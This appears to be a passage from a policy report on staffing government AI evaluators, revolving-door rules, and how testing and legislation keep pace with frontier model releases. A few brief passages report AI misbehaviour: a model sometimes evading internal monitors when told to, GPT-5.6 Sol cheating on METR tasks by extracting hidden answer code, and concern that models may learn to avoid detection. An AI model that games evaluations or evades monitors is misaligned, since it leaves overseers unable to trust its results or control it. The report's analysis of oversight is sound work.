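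It could not rely on statistics to catch the problem. By a standard rule of thumb, reliably detecting a gap as large as the one among patent examiners would take about

16 × 0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 0.085² ≈ 490

decisions about future employers, and as many about other firms. (The 0.67 is roughly midway between the two approval rates.) CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026.

Shive and Forster's results suggest that banks become safer when they hire former regulators, and AI developers might likewise become safer by hiring former evaluators. However, a steadier share price is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The benefits may also go mostly to the largest companies. In a study of the 20 biggest US diversified banks, Brezis and Cariolle found that the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most useful knowledge and connections. If AI followed the same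 pattern, the leading developers would learn the most about how governments test models.

### The rules that apply now

Staff at the three public bodies mainly come under general rules for public servants. In the United States, PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions* (2026) describes a lifetime ban covering specific matters an official personally handled, as well as the one-year bar on contact for senior officials. These rules suit lawyers and lobbyists, who are often valuable to employers because they can deal with their old agency, but they restrict engineers much less. The one-year bar lets a former official advise an employer behind the scenes, so someone from CAISI could join a developer and help it prepare for CAISI's tests without contacting former colleagues. Many of CAISI's engineers are probably below the salary threshold for this bar, because bonuses and the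 extra pay for working in expensive cities don't count towards it.

British civil servants, including AISI's staff, may need approval for a new job when they leave, and the government can impose conditions or a waiting period. EU staff must tell their institution about work they plan to take up within two years of leaving, and the institution can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests. These rules are potentially stronger than the American ones because they can stop someone from taking a job, but they depend on officials being willing to refuse permission. The Commission's outside experts face no waiting period under its regulation on AI evaluations.

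### What stricter rules would cost

The obvious remedy is a longer cooling-off period, a set time during which people who leave can't work for the other side or, in a weaker form, can't contact their old agency. In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), Kalmenovitz and colleagues use a model based on their payroll data to compare this with two alternatives:

| Change to the US rules | Leniency towards firms | Supply of recruits |
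|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the one-year bar to two years | Falls 0.5% | Falls 0.13% |
| Abolish the bar | Rises 1.7% | Rises 0.2% |
| Double the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials | Falls 50% | Falls 4.1% |

Better supervision reduces recruitment more than the longer bar does, but it reduces leniency far more for each recruit lost. Leniency falls by about 12% for every 1% of recruits lost (50 ÷ 4.1), compared with about 4% under the longer bar (0.5 ÷ 0.13). These figures are a model's predictions. The longer bar has little effect in the model partly because officials can avoid the rule by keeping their salaries down. For AISI, better supervision could mean having a second team repeat some of the tests that found nothing.

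A bar on working for any frontier developer would deter far more people than the American bar on contact. An evaluator who could earn $500,000 at a developer would lose about $305,000 by waiting a year, even if the government kept paying a $195,000 salary in the meantime. That would add half as much again to the $610,000 that a two-year stint at AISI already costs such a person. Young recruits who see public testing as a step towards industry might not come at all. The government's own bill would be modest. If 11 people a year left AISI and CAISI for developers, paying them all for the year would cost

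11 × $195,000 ≈ $2.1 million,

or about 2% of the two institutes' combined budgets. A bar of three or six months would cost recruits less and might still be long enough for an institute to replace the tests they knew about.

Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that restrictions on moves to industry can keep talented people out of public service, as do deHaan and colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann add that officials may work harder when they hope for a better job, so a ban could reduce effort as well as bias.

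Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for private auditors in both directions, along with compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. The evidence for restricting people who arrive from industry is weaker. deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and their colleagues, though they had data on few lawyers from private firms. However, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), research on the heads of SEC divisions suggests that appointing leaders from industry may expose regulators to cultural biases. Strict limits on hiring from industry would also exclude people whom public institutes badly need, such as AISI's senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

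A less burdensome rule is recusal, which keeps evaluators from testing the models of a former or prospective employer. US law already bars officials from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job. Recusal works well for former employers because they are known, but less well for future ones, since an evaluator who might join any of four developers would have to sit out nearly every test. In practice, the rule can apply only once job talks begin, and by then the evaluator may have been hoping for an offer for months.

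Shares are simpler to deal with. When employees disclose that they own shares in a company, managers can keep them away from its models, though the financial interest remains. Selling the shares removes that interest, but can be very expensive for someone who leaves a fast-growing developer.

In a secondment, an employer lends someone to the government for a fixed period. This avoids most of the pay problem if the employer keeps paying the person's salary. Secondments are a poor way to borrow staff from a developer, because the evaluator already expects to return to that developer. Borrowing from universities brings in technical skill without that conflict if the university does not depend on the same developers for research money.

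## How the pace of regulators compares with the pace of model releases

AI developers replace their leading models about every two months. Testing a new model usually takes one to four weeks, while passing a law takes years. Critics of government audits conclude that public bodies will always be examining models that customers no longer use. These timelines support the criticism much more for law-making than for testing, since a test can usually be finished before the model is replaced.

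### Three clocks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July and began releasing GPT-6 Astra 56 days later. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, for about a year. Since GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks.

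A new leader may be only slightly better than the last. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven weeks bring

14 × 49 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.9 points,

about the difference between OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which overtook it in March 2025.

Legislation runs on a much slower clock:

| Step | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
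| EU standards for high-risk AI systems: request to original deadline, which the standards bodies missed | May 2023 | April 2025 | 23 months |
| Illinois: signature to start of the audit duty | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 18 months |
| California: SB 813 to the deadline for auditor criteria | September 2026 | 1 January 2028 | About 15 months |

The Illinois wait is 544 days, and at the median pace the leader would change 11 times in that period. The EU's wait was long enough for the scope of its law to change. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations.

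Testing is far quicker than regulation. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects published figures from developers and evaluators on how long evaluators had access to models before release. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The list also omits releases for which nobody disclosed a duration.

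| Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the account |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
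| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. AISI had three working days for Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received a first version of the same model 12 days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Developers choose how long evaluators get, so a thin report from a government institute after three days may reflect a lack of time rather than slow work.

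*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They should therefore have low confidence in a reassuring result.

### How long a result stays current

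If an evaluator starts on release day and needs T days, and the developer replaces the model after L days, the result is available for at most

1 − T/L

of the model's time as the newest. The right value of L is debatable. Opus 5 was the newest Opus model for 60 days, but Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 after only 39.

| Length of test | L = 60 days | L = 49 days (Epoch AI's median) | L = 39 days |
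|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 77% | 71% | 64% |
| 28 days (20 working days) | 53% | 43% | 28% |
| 30 days | 50% | 39% | 23% |
| 90 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows a problem with the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, which take months. An audit that examined only one model would end after the developer had replaced it.

Evaluators who begin a 14-day test a week before launch lose seven days instead of 14, which raises the test's coverage from 77% to 88% when L is 60. If they finish by launch, they lose none. AISI tested early versions of Opus 5, and Anthropic published the findings in the system card on release day. The model had completed an attack on a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a better-defended network, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any other model AISI had tested.

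AISI tested an earlier version of the model than the one customers received. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change so much during 20 working days that the test results no longer apply to the final product. An evaluator who starts early therefore needs time at the end to repeat the most important tests on the release version.

Late evaluation results keep some value because older models stay in use. When Opus 5's filters block a request, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Anthropic found that the complete system scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures of behaviour, because Opus 4.8 is less well aligned. Anyone assessing the current product therefore needs to know about the older model too. Older models also serve as a comparison. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had not reached the company's CB-2 threshold for biological weapons partly because of evidence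 that Mythos 5, an older model, was stronger in that field.

Counting this later use changes the calculation. Take a model that is the newest for 60 days and then gets a quarter as much use for another 240. Its total use equals

60 + 0.25 × 240 = 120 days

at the full rate. A 30-day test misses 30 of those 120 days, so its result is available for 75% of the model's use instead of 50%. If the developer has published the weights, people can go on using the model indefinitely, and a late test is worth still more.

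### The Collingridge dilemma

The argument that regulators are bound to be late predates modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

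Applied to government audits, the argument is that officials can't write a good test for an ability they haven't seen. Once they have, they need time to write the test, run it and defend the result. By then, the developer has released another model and businesses have built products on it. The finding either describes an outdated model or calls for a withdrawal that would hurt too many customers. An old report that found nothing wrong may also do harm if buyers assume it covers the new model.

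This argument is weaker for models that run on a developer's own servers. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone on the day it received the government's letter in June, which no carmaker could do with cars already on the road. Customers lost a service, but the company could undo its release. Nobody can recall published weights, so the dilemma is most serious and the case for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models.

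Testing also reduces the ignorance that creates the dilemma. A test in the weeks before launch reveals a danger while changes are still easy to make. Collingridge put more faith in keeping decisions easy to reverse than in better forecasts. A staged release follows his advice, because a developer that finds a problem can reverse the release while it affects fewer customers.

### Slow laws and slow tests

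The five years it took to develop the EU AI Act, which critics cite, were a one-time delay, whereas slow testing causes a new delay with every model. The two delays need different remedies, and a country can have slow legislators and fast testers, or the reverse.

Once a law exists, officials can use it quickly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information between 22 and 27 days after its powers began. The US government restricted Anthropic's models under a 2018 export law that predates any comparable model. Both the EU and US laws grant broad powers and leave the technical detail to others. The EU's Code of Practice calls for tests that are at least "state of the art", so the standard rises as testing improves, without an amendment.

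Breadth has a cost, as the June order showed, because companies can't tell in advance what a broad law will require of them.

Illinois has the opposite difficulty because its audits come once a year. If a company releases a model every 60 days, its auditor has about six releases to examine at once. If violations are spread evenly over the year, they are six months old on average when the year ends. An annual audit therefore comes soon enough if legislators want to fine companies for false statements, but far too late if they want to stop dangerous launches.

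### What each remedy costs

Auditors could concentrate on a company's practices, which should change more slowly than its models. Brundage and colleagues propose extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring for the parts that change fastest. Anthropic already publishes a system card for each model and, on a separate schedule, a risk report that covers all its models.

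Practices have sometimes changed quickly, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two rounds of new internal controls in the summer of 2026, one after the Hugging Face attack and another when OpenAI realised that Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, put people on call to stop suspicious runs, and began requiring models to pass alignment tests before internal use. An audit that ended in June would have missed these changes. An auditor who studies only practices also cannot say whether the latest model could help someone make a weapon.

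Continuous monitoring would catch such changes sooner. Even developers keep revising their results after launch. In the 26 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI made six entries in the change log, including corrections to some health scores and information on two new models. An outside evaluator could cheaply run a fixed set of tests on the public version of a model every night and investigate when the scores moved, but it would see only what customers see. Monitoring what a model does for its users takes far more computing power, and a government that did it would be reading private conversations. Monitors can also fail. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its internal monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

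The AI Security Institute allows one to two weeks even for an automated evaluation. The tests take only a few days, and staff need the rest of the time to check the results and write them up. The institute also advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026) shows why people still have to check. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. Depending on how METR counted the cheating, it got three very different results:

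| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these three numbers a robust measurement. Faster computers would have produced them sooner, but someone would still have had to interpret them.

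Governments could also have several contractors test a model at the same time. For Opus 5, one of Anthropic's contractors, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours attacking the safeguards, which five people could do in two and a half working days. But extra people can't shorten every stage. If a 20-day test includes 8 days of preparation and reporting that have to happen in order, doubling the staff shortens only the other 12 days, and the test takes

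8 + 12 ÷ 2 = 14 days.

No number of contractors could finish it in fewer than eight. Hiring them also takes time. About six months passed between the AI Office's call for bids and the start of one winning project. A government that wants fast help has to sign contracts long before it knows which models it will test.

Evaluators with standing access can use a company's models throughout development, which gives them a head start on every release. It can also help them answer questions that no short test can. METR saw Sol's fairly open misbehaviour as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would notice something worse. If future models misbehave less, evaluators will need to know whether the models have improved or have learned to avoid detection, and METR believes that only deep access to the company's internal systems can settle this. Deeper access can also help when testing time is short. Charnock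 and colleagues explain that evaluators need fewer samples for a precise result if they can see the probability a model gives to each possible next word.

Standing access would take up developers' staff time and increase the risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues think companies can limit that risk by keeping the model on their own servers and recording what evaluators do. Governments would have to worry more about losing access. In 2025, Anthropic gave government researchers systems at several stages of development and changed its defences because of what they found (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). A year later, AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

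The surest remedy is to make release wait for the test. No model would then reach the public untested, but every model would arrive later. If each waits 28 days while the developer keeps working on the next, releases still come 60 days apart. The public is simply always four weeks behind, which at Epoch AI's rate of progress means

14 × 28 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.1 points

on the capability index. That seems a modest price for most customers. It would be much higher for a company that had to wait while its rivals did not, because 28 days is more than half of the median time at the top. A waiting rule would therefore have to cover all the leading developers, including foreign ones. It would also delay defenders who want the new model to find flaws in their own software. And it would do nothing about a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which was how the Hugging Face attack happened.

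### Companies and governments can change the pace

Developers decide when to release a model, and in 2026 they sometimes delayed or restricted access. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards, and restricted the model's use as a coding agent before giving more staff access. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April and limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations in September.

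Astra still came out 56 days after the general release of GPT-5.6. A two-month release cycle can therefore include a safety delay of a few weeks without stopping a company from competing.

These pauses are weaker evidence that companies would wait for a regulator. They mostly followed an incident, an alarming result or a government request, and the company usually decided when to resume. Some pauses slowed testing instead of releases. Anthropic suspended some external cyber evaluations after the summer's incidents but still launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Releasing models while suspending outside tests widens the gap between what a developer has released and what outsiders have examined.

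Governments can move fast too. In June, the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 within days of its release. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 followed two weeks later. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, about 20 government-approved organisations got access, and OpenAI said it did not want such control to become the norm. The company still used the delay to continue testing, and later called the testing before general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet".

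In June the government restricted a model before showing why. It had time to publish a comparison of Fable 5 with rival models, because the restrictions lasted 18 days and AISI's timetable allows no more than two weeks for a set of automated tests.
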